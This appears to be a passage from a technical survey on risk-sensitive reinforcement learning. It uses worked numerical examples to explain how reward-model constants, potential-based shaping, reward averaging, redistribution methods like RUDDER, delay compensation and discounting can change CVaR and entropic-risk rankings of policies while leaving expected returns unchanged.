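Rewards of 2 and 1 imply a 73% probability that the first response is preferred, and so do rewards of 102 and 101. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that adding the same amount to both rewards leaves the probability unchanged, even if the amount depends on the prompt. The comparisons therefore determine the reward only up to a separate constant for each prompt.

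These constants have the same effect as starting potentials with the sign reversed. They shift the expected reward of every policy by the same amount, so they don't matter in ordinary RLHF, but they can change which policy has the highest CVaR when it is pooled over all answers to all prompts. Suppose A and B are two prompts. A reward model that scores the answer to B at 20 and one that scores it at 3 fit every same-prompt comparison equally well, but they lead to opposite choices in A. Same-prompt comparisons therefore do not determine which policy has the highest pooled CVaR. In practice the constants depend on the network's starting weights, its regularisation and how it generalises across prompts, and the comparisons can't be used to check them.

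Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) already use this kind of pooling in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. They draw a batch of prompts, generate an answer to each and update the model only on the answers with the lowest returns. They start with the full batch and gradually reduce the share they keep to α. Because they compare returns across prompts, a prompt with a low constant gets more training than one with a high constant, even if the answers are equally good.

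The objection does not undermine their experiments, because their scores came from sentiment and toxicity classifiers, which rate any text on a common scale. GPT-2 continuations of film reviews with very negative openings had an average sentiment score of −0.44 after risk-averse training and −1.16 after ordinary RLHF. The problem would arise if a developer replaced the classifier with a reward model trained only on comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

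*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by taking the CVaR of the rewards over possible answers to each prompt separately, then averaging over prompts. Adding a constant to one prompt's rewards changes that prompt's CVaR by the same amount under every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same. In the example, the average is 12.5 for the sure 5 and 10 for the gamble. Lowering the reward for B by 17 changes these to 4 and 1.5, so the gap is still 2.5.

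Liu and colleagues' algorithm generates several answers per prompt and trains a second network to predict the threshold below which an answer counts as bad. This network takes the prompt as input, so the threshold can shift with the prompt's constant. Liu and colleagues say that Chaudhary and colleagues' earlier algorithm has the same per-prompt objective, but it generates one answer for each sampled prompt and selects answers across the batch. In most of Liu and colleagues' tests, a version of the new algorithm trained for a single risk level outperformed the earlier one at that level. They suggest that gradient-based optimisation of CVaR works better than discarding the high-scoring answers. If their baseline also selected answers across prompts, the two methods had different objectives as well as different optimisers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the optimiser.

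Averaging per-prompt CVaRs limits the weight that training gives to rare, dangerous prompts. A dangerous prompt that makes up 1% of the data gets 1% of the weight in the objective, however badly the model answers it. In a pooled CVaR at α = 0.05, the answers to that prompt can make up a fifth of the tail. Chaudhary and colleagues want training to concentrate on dangerous prompts in this way, which makes sense only if rewards for different prompts are comparable.

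Adding a constant to the scores of every answer to a prompt can still change the result when a trained model is compared with a reference model. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) proposes a constraint based on first-order stochastic dominance. Applied to costs, which are scores for harm, it requires that the trained model be no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given cost. For example, say the constraint is applied to costs pooled over two equally common prompts. The reference model has costs of 1 and 2 on them, and the trained model has costs of 2 and 1. The trained model passes because the two distributions are identical. If the cost of every answer to the second prompt rises by 1, the reference model has costs of 1 and 3, and the trained model has a cost of 2 on both. The trained model now fails because it exceeds a cost of 1 on both prompts, while the reference model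 does so on only one.

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, avoid the problem by assuming that every episode starts in the same known state and that people compare each run with one fixed reference run. The learner estimates how much better or worse each run is than the reference. This shifts every estimated return by the same constant, the reference run's return, so the ranking of policies by CVaR doesn't change.

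That result would not hold for a language model with a different reference answer for each prompt, because subtracting the reference's reward would replace one set of prompt constants with another. If the reference answers earn 5 in A and 20 in B, the sure 5 and the answer to B both score 0, and the gamble scores −5 or 7. The pooled CVaR at α = 0.5 is 0 for the sure amount and −2.5 for the gamble, so the agent takes the sure 5, although it would gamble under the original rewards. This may be a sensible objective, since it penalises answers that fall short of an established standard, but the selected policy depends on the choice of references.

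Ni and Lai also point out that CVaR can give a run up to 1/α times its ordinary weight, so errors in the estimated rewards of the worst runs are more harmful than under expected return. At α = 0.05 the factor is 20, and it also applies to a misplaced prompt constant.

Comparisons between answers to different prompts would supply the missing information. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that the theory allows such comparisons and proposes using them to improve annotation quality. With enough such comparisons, only one constant for the whole reward function would remain undetermined, and that constant does not affect CVaR rankings.

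### Potential left over at the end of an episode

The final term, γⁿΦ(sₙ), can change the agent's behaviour even if it maximises expected return. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two end states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a common previous state with potential 0, the shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first state, despite its zero reward, whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

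Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last transition, but this leaves the potential of the second-to-last state in the return. To avoid this, the potential itself has to be zero at the end of the episode.

When a time limit ends a run, it is easy to overlook that the potential of the final state must count as zero. If training stops a run after 100 steps, this applies to whatever state the agent is in at that point, though the same state can keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it. If the final potential isn't set to zero, it leaves an extra term in the return, whose size depends strongly on the discount factor. With potentials between 0 and 50, this term is at most 18.3 after 100 steps at γ = 0.99, and at most about 0.001 at γ = 0.9.

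Grześ also shows that, without discounting, giving every end state the same potential C does not change the optimal policy. It adds C to the return of every episode, so if all episodes start in the same state, the optimal policy under CVaR or ERM does not change either. With discounting, it adds γⁿC to the return of an episode that lasts n steps. If C = 100 and γ = 0.9, an episode that ends after 2 steps gains 81 and one that ends after 10 steps gains 35. A positive C therefore rewards finishing early and makes returns more variable when episode length is random.

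If all runs start in the same state, the variance of the shaped return is

Var(G) + Var(L) + 2 Cov(G, L), where L = γⁿΦ(sₙ).

The covariance can be negative, so a leftover potential may hide risk or add to it. Taken on its own, the choice in A is between a sure 5 and an even chance of 0 or 12, with no discounting. The potential is 0 at the start and after the sure 5, but not after the gamble.

| Final potential after a loss and a win | Returns of the gamble | Expected return | Variance | CVaR at α = 0.5 |
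|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 or 12 | 6 | 36 | 0 |
| 6 and −6 | 6 or 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| −6 and 6 | −6 or 18 | 6 | 144 | −6 |

An agent that maximises expected return gambles in all three cases. At α = 0.5, an agent that maximises CVaR takes the sure 5 under the original rewards but gambles in the second case, because the leftover potential raises the return when the gamble loses. The third case can cause the opposite error in a less cautious agent, with α = 0.9. This agent gambles under the original rewards, where the gamble's CVaR is 5.33, but takes the sure 5 when the leftover potentials lower that CVaR to 4.67.

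These potentials satisfy a condition under which shaping keeps optimal policies optimal. Forbes and colleagues prove this result in their work on intrinsic motivation (extra rewards for exploring), which extends the theory to potentials that depend on the agent's whole history. The condition is that, at every step, the action does not affect the expected value of the discounted final potential minus the current potential. The final potential may vary with the agent's actions if the current potential offsets this dependence on average. In the example, the expected final potential is 0 whichever option the agent chooses, so the condition holds. The same policies therefore have the highest expected return under both reward schemes, but the risk of those policies can differ between the schemes.

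### Random potentials

In all these cases, the potential of each state is a fixed number. Gimelfarb and colleagues consider potentials that are random variables. For example, an expert advising on a medical treatment might describe several possible outcomes for the patient instead of giving a single estimate. The potential of a state is then a distribution of hypothetical returns, and the shaping reward contains random draws from it.

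If random potentials are drawn independently, they do not change the optimal policies of an agent that maximises expected return. The proof starts from the equation that relates the distribution of returns in one state to the distributions in the next states, and subtracts the potential from both sides. In each state, this lowers the expected return of every action by the state's average potential, so their ranking by expected return does not change.

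If the potential is drawn afresh at every evaluation, however, the shaping terms cancel only on average, because the draw added when the agent enters a state generally differs from the draw subtracted when it leaves. Suppose a robot can take a hill route with a return of 10 or a valley route with a return of 9, without discounting. The hill has a potential of 5 or −5 with equal probability. The two draws add −10, 0 or 10 to the return, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The expected return of the hill route is still 10, but its CVaR at α = 0.5 falls to 5 and its ERM at β = 0.2 falls to 5.66. A robot that maximises either measure takes the valley route, although neither route carried any risk before shaping. If the robot used the same draw on entering and leaving the hill, the terms would cancel in every run.

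For risk-sensitive agents, Gimelfarb and colleagues derive a condition on the risk measure U. If Z is the remaining return after an action and Φ is the random potential of the state, the measure must be additive:

U(Z + Φ) = U(Z) + U(Φ).

The expectation of a sum always equals the sum of the expectations. Most risk measures don't have this property, because two risks can partly offset each other when added. An agent using such a measure could then prefer an action because its return happens to balance the randomness of the potential.

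Their first example is the entropic measure. If Z and Φ are independent, the expected value of exp(−β(Z + Φ)) is the product of the expected values of exp(−βZ) and exp(−βΦ), and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Weighted averages of entropic measures with different values of β are additive for the same reason. They state, citing a 2004 result by Goovaerts and colleagues, that no other measures meet their assumptions and are additive for independent risks.

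One of these assumptions is that the value of a combined risk is at least the sum of the separate values. They state that the entropic measure meets it, but it does not always. Doubling the delivery robot's ford combines two perfectly correlated risks, each with an ERM of 7.53, but the total has an ERM of 8.03, which is less than their sum of 15.06. The calculation for independent risks does not need this assumption.

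The second example is tail value-at-risk, which in their notation is CVaR applied to the upper end of the distribution. It is additive if the two quantities are comonotone, meaning that they always rise and fall together. The same is true of CVaR on the lower tail. For example, if one amount is equally likely to be 0 or 12, the other is equally likely to be 0 or 4, and both are low in the same runs, the total is 0 or 16. The worst half of the total then combines the worst halves of its parts. If the amounts were independent, the total would be 0, 4, 12 or 16 with equal probability, and its CVaR at α = 0.5 would be 2, although each part has a CVaR of 0.

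The second example is weaker than it appears because shaping subtracts the potential of the current state. The original return is therefore the shaped return plus the potential, so the shaped return and the potential must be comonotone, meaning that they rise and fall together. It is not enough for the original return to be comonotone with the potential.

The table compares a sure 5 with an even chance of 0 or 12 when the agent loses a potential of 0 or 20, each with probability 1/2. CVaR uses α = 0.5 and ERM uses β = 0.2.

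| Relation between potential and gamble | CVaR: sure 5 | CVaR: gamble | ERM: sure 5 | ERM: gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No potential | 5 | 0 | 5 | 3.03 |
| Independent | −15 | −14 | −11.63 | −13.59 |
| Potential is 20 when the gamble wins | −15 | −8 | −11.63 | −5.45 |
| Potential is 20 when the gamble loses | −15 | −20 | −11.63 | −16.54 |

The gamble's expected return is 1 higher than the sure amount's in every row. With an independent potential, the ERM agent still takes the sure 5, because the values of both options fall by the same amount, about 16.6. The CVaR agent switches to the gamble, for much the same reason that the original agent gambled in A. The loss of 20 determines which runs are in the worst half, and within that half only the gamble's average matters.

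In the third row, the gamble and the potential are comonotone, but both agents switch. The agent loses 20 to the potential only in runs where the gamble pays 12, so gambling partly offsets the loss. This link could arise if the potential came from simulated runs with the same random events, such as the weather, as the agent's own run. Gimelfarb and colleagues warn that the entropic measure is unsuitable when returns from different tasks are correlated.

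Their agent is greedy at each state, so it can respond to shaping differently from an agent that maximises a static criterion. For instance, fixed potentials that differ between start states do not affect the greedy agent. In state A it compares only the returns available from A, so at α = 0.5 it takes the sure 5 whatever the potential of B.

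## What happens when a reward is averaged or paid at a different time?

Replacing a random reward with its mean keeps every policy's expected return the same but changes how widely returns vary, so a risk-averse agent may choose a different policy. Delaying a reward does not change the agent's choices under a static criterion if the designer divides the reward by γᵏ, where k is the delay that actually occurs. The same correction can still change the choices of an agent that measures risk on single rewards, because that agent's risk depends on how rewards are spread over the episode.

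### Hiding risk and adding it

Averaging the delivery robot's crossing payment makes the ford appear to return 14.4 every time. A robot that maximises CVaR at α = 0.2 therefore switches from the road to the ford, although one crossing in five still ends in the mud.

Averaging a random reward can also add risk if that reward offsets another risk. Suppose a farmer's crop sells for 10 in a good year and nothing in a bad one, with equal odds. Insurance pays 10 in a bad year and nothing in a good one, so an insured farmer receives 10 either way. If a model replaces the payout with its average, 5, the insured farmer appears to receive 15 in a good year and 5 in a bad one. If the insurance costs 6, the CVaR at α = 0.5 is 0 without insurance and 4 with it, so the farmer should buy. Under the averaged payout, the CVaR with insurance is −1, so the farmer declines.

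If X is the random reward and Y is the rest of the return, replacing X with its mean lowers the variance of the return by

Var(X) + 2 Cov(X, Y).

In the ford example there is no other reward, so the whole variance of 51.84 disappears. In the farmer example, the expression is 25 − 50 = −25, so the variance rises from 0 to 25.

Averaging a reward cannot add risk if the randomness it removes is unrelated to everything else in the run, as when a customer's tip is random and does not affect the robot's later actions. The new return is then the expected value of the original return, given the run's states and actions. Under CVaR, ERM and every concave utility, this average is worth at least as much as the original return. The error can therefore only make the agent take too much risk.

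### Averaging the shaping term

Potential-based shaping depends on the next state, but some software accepts rewards only as a function of the current state and action. A designer may then replace the shaping term with its average over next states. This keeps expected returns the same, but the potentials no longer cancel in each run.

Suppose a starting state leads to "win" or "lose" with equal odds, and the agent receives 10 one step after a win and nothing after a loss, with no discounting. The potential of each state is its expected value, which is 5 at the start, 10 in "win" and 0 in "lose". With true shaping, the agent receives 10 − 5 = 5 on reaching "win" and 0 − 5 = −5 on reaching "lose". The next step gives 10 − 10 = 0 after a win and 0 after a loss, so the totals are 5 and −5, which are the original returns of 10 and 0 minus the starting potential.

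If the designer averages the shaping term, the first step gives 5 − 5 = 0 in both cases. The next step still gives 0, so both totals are 0 and the gamble looks risk-free.

The general formula follows from the error in predicting the next potential:

δₜ₊₁ = Φ(sₜ₊₁) − E[Φ(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ, aₜ].

Averaged shaping adds γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) − γδₜ₊₁ to the reward at step t. The potentials cancel as usual, but the errors remain. If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, the return is

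G − Φ(s₀) − (γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + … + γⁿδₙ).

Each error has a mean of zero, whatever has happened before, so the sum does not affect expected returns. The errors are zero if the next state is certain or if all possible next states have the same potential. Otherwise, they can increase or reduce the spread of returns.

The table shows how averaged shaping affects the gamble for several choices of potential, all with a starting potential of 5. True shaping gives totals of 5 and −5 in every row.

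| Potential of win and lose | Error after win and lose | Total after win and lose | CVaR at α = 0.5 | CVaR at α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 5 and −5 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7.5 and 2.5 | 2.5 and −2.5 | 2.5 and −2.5 | −2.5 | −0.28 |
| 5 and 5 | 0 and 0 | 5 and −5 | −5 | −0.56 |
| 0 and 10 | −5 and 5 | 10 and −10 | −10 | −1.11 |

Suppose the agent can instead take a sure reward of 4, which shaping lowers to −1. Under the original rewards, a cautious agent (α = 0.5) takes the sure 4 and a less cautious one (α = 0.9) gambles. Averaging with potentials of 10 and 0 makes the cautious agent gamble. Averaging with potentials of 0 and 10, which rank the two states in the wrong order, makes the less cautious agent take the sure amount.

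Averaging hides the most risk when the potential is accurate, which is also when the potential helps learning most. If Φ equals the expected return of a deterministic policy, and rewards depend only on the state and action, the errors from averaging add up to exactly G − Φ(s₀), so every run of that policy returns 0.

### Averaging over a language model's answers

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) proposes VeriFree, which averages a reward in much the same way when training language models. Normally, the model writes its reasoning and then an answer, and a program gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In VeriFree, the model writes only the reasoning, and the reward is the probability that the model would give the correct answer after it.

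The purpose is to reduce noise in training. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) states that the method's estimator has no greater variance than one that samples an answer, if only one answer string counts as correct and the program checks for an exact match. The expected reward is also the same under these conditions, so a model trained to maximise it has the same objective.

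When a model is trained to maximise CVaR, averaging the rewards can change which policy is best. Suppose that, on one question, every piece of reasoning from policy A leads to the correct answer with probability 0.6. Half of policy B's reasoning always leads to the correct answer, and the other half does so with probability 0.3, for an overall success rate of 0.65. With rewards of 0 and 1, the CVaR at α = 0.5 is 0.2 for A and 0.3 for B. If each piece of reasoning instead receives its average reward, the CVaR is 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B, so A now ranks higher.

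For a 0-or-1 reward on a single question, the success rate determines the whole reward distribution, so no criterion that favours success can prefer A. Averaging removes the randomness of the final answer but keeps the differences between pieces of reasoning. That may be useful to a developer who wants consistently sound reasoning, but a user who receives one answer still faces a 0-or-1 outcome.

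*RLPR* (2025) uses a related reward that does not preserve even the mean. It averages the probabilities of the tokens (the pieces of text that a model produces one at a time) in the correct answer. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the model produces it with probability 0.09, but the average is 0.5. *RLPR* reports that this average gives a more robust signal and correlates better with answer quality.

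### Return equivalence in RUDDER

An agent that receives its only reward at the end of a long episode has difficulty learning which actions led to it. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) addresses this by redistributing the reward to earlier steps. The method trains a neural network to predict the final return at every step, and rewards each action by the change in the prediction. It learned faster than the baseline algorithm on 32 of 52 Atari games and more slowly on the other 20.

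Two decision processes that differ only in their rewards are called return-equivalent if every policy has the same expected return in both. They are called strictly return-equivalent if every complete sequence of states and actions also has the same expected return in both.

Two strictly return-equivalent processes are guaranteed to have the same return on every trajectory only if the states and actions determine the return. If the reward is still random given the states and actions, the two processes can differ in risk. Arjona-Medina and colleagues explicitly define reward redistribution to allow redistributing either a sequence's realised return or its expected return. Their theorem that redistribution preserves optimal policies concerns expected return.

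In the ideal redistribution, the expected reward for each step is the difference between successive action values,

q(sₜ, aₜ) − q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁),

where q is the expected final reward given the current state and action. The reward for the initial step is q(s₀, a₀). These amounts add up to the last action value, which is the expected final reward given the last state and action, and not necessarily the reward that the agent receives.

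To make up the difference, Arjona-Medina and colleagues add a correction at the end, equal to the realised reward minus the rewards already given. The total then equals the realised return in every run, even if the network predicts badly. They also use a version that divides the correction equally among all steps, which gives the same total. They note that the correction can be set to zero if the network is perfect, because the remaining variance does not matter for their purposes. A risk-sensitive agent's objective, however, includes that variance.

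One of their test problems shows how much of the risk can come from the correction. An agent moves around a grid that contains a bomb, and if it has visited the bomb, it receives 1,000 with probability 0.5 at the end of the episode. Ignoring the rewards for movement, a perfect network without the correction gives a total of 500 in every run that visits the bomb, while with the correction the total is either 1,000 or 0. At α = 0.5, the CVaR of this payment is 500 without the correction and 0 with it.

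Without the correction, the win/lose gamble keeps its risk only if the state records the outcome. When "win" and "lose" are separate states, the action value starts at 5 and moves to 10 or 0, so the redistributed rewards are 5 and then 5 or −5, for totals of 10 or 0. If the modeller merges them into a single state that gives a reward of 10 or 0 at random, the last action value is 5 in every run, and the risk disappears unless the correction restores it.

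Shaping is a special case of redistribution if the potential is zero at the start and end of the episode. Arjona-Medina and colleagues point out that a designer can always arrange this by adding a new initial state and a new final state. In the earlier example with random starts, the agent would receive B's potential of 17 as a reward for entering B from the new initial state, which would restore B's return from 3 to 20.

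### Newer ways of redistributing rewards

A redistribution method is safe under a static criterion if and only if its discounted rewards add up to the realised return in every run, up to a constant that is the same in every run. Muni and colleagues' redistribution for CVaR and a recent method for training conversational agents both meet this condition.

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?*, train a language model to agree on plans with a partner who has private information, such as whether a colleague can attend a meeting. Each scenario has two versions with different correct plans. The final reward gives 0.8 for a plan that works and 0.2 for a conversation that supports it. After each turn, they ask the model what plan it would record if the conversation ended there, and assign the answer a potential. The potential includes 0.25 for a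 plan that fits its own version of the scenario and, once the deciding fact is available, another 0.10 if the plan from the other version does not fit.

The potential is zero at the start and end, and there is no discounting. If a model has no workable plan after its first turn, has one worth 0.35 after its second, and earns the full reward of 1 at the end, its three rewards are 0, 0.35 and 0.65. If the conversation instead ends in complete failure, they are 0, 0.35 and −0.35. The totals are 1 and 0, the same as without redistribution.

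The model samples each plan, so the potentials are random, but they still cancel because the method adds and subtracts the same recorded value. Kang and colleagues report that the success rate rose from 20.4% to 28.3%, compared with 25.0% for a standard algorithm that received the whole reward at the end. These are average success rates and don't measure risk.

In *RREDCoT*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) adapt RUDDER to the reasoning of language models. They divide the reasoning into segments and give each one a share of the training signal, based on how much it raises the estimated chance of a correct answer. They state that the shares must add up to 1 to preserve the return, and that several popular training methods violate this condition.

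In their main experiment, however, Ielanskyi and colleagues normalise the shares by the sum of their absolute values, so the shares add up to 1 only if none is negative. If three segments change the estimate by 0.5, −0.2 and 0.3, the absolute values add up to 1, but the shares add up to only 0.6. Another correct answer whose estimate rises at every segment would receive the full amount. This normalisation can therefore change the ranking of policies under risk-sensitive criteria, and even under expected return. In a smaller experiment, they use a softmax, which produces positive shares that add up to 1.

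Their definition of return also averages over the answers the model might give after its reasoning, as VeriFree does. Shares that add up to 1 would preserve this average, but they could not restore the risk that the averaging has already removed.

Other methods preserve a prediction of the return. In the implementation of RUDDER in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026), the redistributed rewards add up to the network's prediction, which only approximates the realised return. If the network predicts 6 both for runs that return 10 and for runs that return 2, a risk-averse agent cannot tell that the second kind is worse. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes earlier methods that choose a reward for each state and action to minimise the squared error between their sum and the return. Such a fit approximates the mean return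 and leaves out random variation that the states and actions don't explain.

*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) proposes moving rewards to the events that best explain them, while keeping the total amount the same. The learning algorithm can then apply a discount factor. Without discounting, the realised return stays the same. With γ = 0.9, moving a reward of 10 from step 10 to step 2 raises its contribution from 3.49 to 8.10, so the designer also has to change its size to keep the discounted return the same.

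### Exact and average compensation for delay

A fixed delay is easy to compensate for, but delays are often random. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 10 immediately, but the designer delivers it at the end of the episode, which comes 2 or 10 steps later with equal odds. With γ = 0.9, the designer must increase the reward to 10/0.9² = 12.35 after the short delay and 10/0.9¹⁰ = 28.68 after the long one so that it always contributes 10 to the return.

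A designer who must fix the amount in advance might divide by the average discount, which is (0.81 + 0.349)/2 = 0.579. The payment is then 17.26 in both cases and contributes either 13.98 or 6.02. The average is still 10, but the agent now faces a gamble. Dividing by the discount for the average delay of 6 steps would also make the average too high, because γᵏ is convex in k.

| Compensation | Payment after 2 and 10 steps | Contribution to the return | Mean | CVaR at α = 0.5 |
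|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 12.35 and 28.68 | 10 and 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Average discount | 17.26 and 17.26 | 13.98 and 6.02 | 10 | 6.02 |
| Discount for the average delay | 18.82 and 18.82 | 15.24 and 6.56 | 10.90 | 6.56 |

Under exact compensation, an agent offered a sure 9 at once instead would refuse it, whatever its attitude to risk. Compensation by the average discount introduces a gamble over the date of payment. An agent that maximises CVaR at α = 0.5 would then take the sure 9, as would an agent using ERM at β = 0.2, which values the gamble at 8.56, although neither agent has become more cautious.

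Delays can also vary within a single episode. *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (2025) defines a reward delay that delivers each reward k steps late, with any remaining rewards delivered together at the last step. Rewards earned near the end are thus delayed by fewer than k steps. With k = 3 and γ = 0.9, dividing every reward by 0.9³ would make a reward earned on the last step about 37% too large, because that reward isn't delayed. Exact compensation requires dividing each reward by the discount for its own delay before adding the rewards together.

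### Volatility and utilities within an episode

A stream of ten rewards of 1 has the same undiscounted return as a stream of nine zeros followed by a reward of 10. Both average 1 per step, but the variance of the individual rewards is 0 in the first stream and (9 × 1 + 81)/10 = 9 in the second. An agent that penalises this per-step variance prefers the first stream, even though both are deterministic.

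*Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction* (Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues, 2019) develops a discounted version of this measure. The expected return is multiplied by 1 − γ to get J, a weighted average of the reward per step. Reward volatility is the average squared difference between the rewards and J, with the same weights. The agent maximises J minus λ times the volatility, so a larger λ makes it more cautious.

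Exact re-timing can change this agent's choice even though it preserves the return. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever and γ = 0.9, so the return is 10, J is 1 and the volatility is 0. The designer delays every other reward by one step, starting with the first, and divides it by 0.9. The agent then receives 0 and 2.11 in turn. The return and J are unchanged, but the volatility rises to 1.11. With λ = 0.2, the agent's score falls from 1 to 0.78, so it would choose a steady 0.8 per step instead.

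Bisi and colleagues regard this sensitivity as an advantage. They are thinking of traders whose results are checked daily, for whom a large temporary loss is a problem even if a gain is certain to follow. In their example, two policies have returns with zero variance, but one has 100 times the reward volatility of the other. If the volatile policy has a slightly higher return, a mean-variance agent always chooses it, while their agent may choose the steadier one. Preferring the steadier policy makes sense when the timing of rewards matters in itself, but not when a designer has moved the rewards only to help the agent learn.

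They also prove that the variance of the return is at most the reward volatility divided by (1 − γ)². An agent with no reward volatility therefore has no variance in its return, but a return with no variance can still come from volatile rewards. In the example of delayed payments, the bound is 111 while the true variance is 0.

Averaging a reward can lower the per-step variance while raising the variance of the total. For the insured farmer, ignoring the fee, the two payments are 10 and 0 in some order, so the per-step variance is 25 and the total has no variance. Replacing the insurance payout with its mean of 5 lowers the per-step variance to 12.5 but raises the variance of the total to 25. More generally, replacing a reward with its mean for the given state and action never increases the per-step variance, or reward volatility, because it removes the variation around that mean and leaves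 the overall mean unchanged. An agent that uses volatility in place of the variance of the return could therefore measure a fall in risk when the risk of the whole episode has increased.

A utility function can also produce different preferences depending on whether the agent applies it to the whole return or to each reward. Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, begin with a utility of the total reward and a function that gives some episodes more weight than others. They note that the designer must separately specify whether the agent receives the utility throughout the episode or only at the end. To speed up learning, they then use a utility for each step and add these up.

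An agent can receive a total reward of 10 as an even stream of ten rewards of 1 or an uneven stream with a single reward of 10. If the agent applies a square-root utility to the total, both streams score √10 = 3.16. If it adds up the square roots of the single rewards, the even stream scores 10 and the uneven one 3.16. Exponential utility also becomes sensitive to timing when the agent applies it to each reward separately. At β = 0.2, the even stream then scores −8.19 and the uneven one −9.14, although exponential utility of the whole return rates them equally.

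In most of their work, Markowitz and colleagues use the reward itself as the utility, so the utilities of the steps add up to the utility of the total. Their weights depend on how an episode's total reward ranks among those of other episodes, so moving a reward to a different step of an undiscounted episode does not change the weights. A designer who wants a curved utility of the whole episode can give the agent, at each step, the change in the utility of its running total. With a square-root utility, for example, rewards of 1 and 3 become √1 = 1 and √4 − √1 = 1, which add up to the utility of the total, √4 = 2.

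## Is a discount factor still equivalent to a chance of termination?

Replacing a discount factor with the matching constant chance of termination leaves each policy's expected return unchanged but changes its risk, because termination makes the episode's length random, whereas discounting multiplies each later reward by a known weight. An agent that maximises ERM or CVaR therefore assigns less risk to the discounted version and may choose a different policy.

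### Why the expected returns agree

Suppose the episode continues after each step with probability γ, whatever the agent has done. Let N be the number of steps that take place, so that N exceeds t with probability γᵗ. Let 1[N > t] equal 1 if step t takes place and 0 if it does not, and let rₜ be the reward that step t would bring. The expected total reward, without discounting, is then

E[Σ rₜ1[N > t]] = Σ E[rₜ1[N > t]] = Σ E[rₜ] × γᵗ = E[Σ γᵗrₜ].

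The first and last equalities use linearity of expectation. The middle one uses the assumption that termination is independent of the rewards. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) gives the same identity for a geometric stopping time.

When the agent is risk-averse, independence still holds but linearity does not. The risk of a sum depends on how its terms vary together, and these terms are closely linked because an episode that ends before step 5 loses the reward at that step and at every later one.

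For any given sequence of rewards, the discounted return is the average of the total reward over all possible ending times. Discounting therefore averages out the randomness in the ending time, which is unrelated to everything else in the run. As with the customer's random tip, the resulting error can only make a policy look better under CVaR, ERM or a concave utility. Some policies gain more than others, so the error can still change their ranking.

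### A cost at every step

*Stationary Policies are Optimal in Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with EVaR* (Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2024), the preprint of *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, shows how discounting differs from random termination, using a process with one state and one action. Every step gives a reward of −0.2, and 0.9 is either the discount factor or the probability of continuing. With discounting, the return is −0.2/(1 − 0.9) = −2 in every run, so its entropic risk measure (ERM) is −2 for every risk coefficient β. With termination, the total reward is −0.2N, where N is the number of steps before the process ends. N averages 10, so the expected total is also −2, but the total varies widely between runs.

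The ERM of the terminating version follows from the distribution of N. The episode lasts exactly n steps with probability 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹, so

E[exp(0.2βN)] = Σ 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ × exp(0.2βn), for n = 1, 2, 3, …

Each term equals the previous one multiplied by 0.9 exp(0.2β). If this factor is below 1, the sum is finite, and

ERM = −(1/β) log[0.1 exp(0.2β)/(1 − 0.9 exp(0.2β))].

The factor reaches 1 at β = −log(0.9)/0.2, or about 0.527. At this β and above, the weight the ERM gives an episode grows with the episode's length at least as fast as the episode's probability shrinks, so the sum is infinite and the ERM is minus infinity.

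| Criterion | Discounted | Terminating |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | −2 | −2 |
| ERM, β = 0.1 | −2 | −2.21 |
| ERM, β = 0.25 | −2 | −2.68 |
| ERM, β = 0.4 | −2 | −3.66 |
| ERM, β = 0.5 | −2 | −6.06 |
| ERM, β = 0.527 | −2 | Minus infinity |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | −2 | −7.68 |

The CVaR averages over the worst 5% of runs, which are the longest. About 4.7% of runs last at least 30 steps, with an average length of 39, and runs of 29 steps make up the rest of the 5%. The average length in this tail is 38.4 steps, which gives a total penalty of 7.68.

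Now suppose the agent can avoid the process by accepting a reward of −2.5 at the start. If the designer models termination by discounting, an agent that uses ERM at β = 0.25 refuses, because it values the process at −2. If the model includes the random ending, the agent accepts, because it values the process at −2.68.

If each step instead earns 0.2, the risk is that the episode ends early. The expected total is 2, but one run in ten ends after a single step, so the CVaR at α = 0.05 is 0.2. The ERM at β = 0.5 is 1.44. The loss from ignoring termination is limited here because the total is never below 0.2, whereas if every step has a cost, the total cost has no upper limit.

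### A different choice of target

The equivalence is commonly stated, including in work on risk-averse agents. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, write that discounting "models unknown termination times", alongside its other uses. Their own example shows how much this interpretation matters. An agent on a grid commits to one of six targets, and the more distant ones take longer to reach. Each target pays one of two equally likely amounts, except for the fourth, which always pays 20. The discount factor is 0.8.

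The table gives their values under expected return and under ERM at β = 0.5. In the last column, a 0.8 probability of surviving each step replaces the discount factor, so the agent receives either the full payment or nothing.

| Target | Payment | Step | Expected return | ERM, discounted | ERM, terminating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
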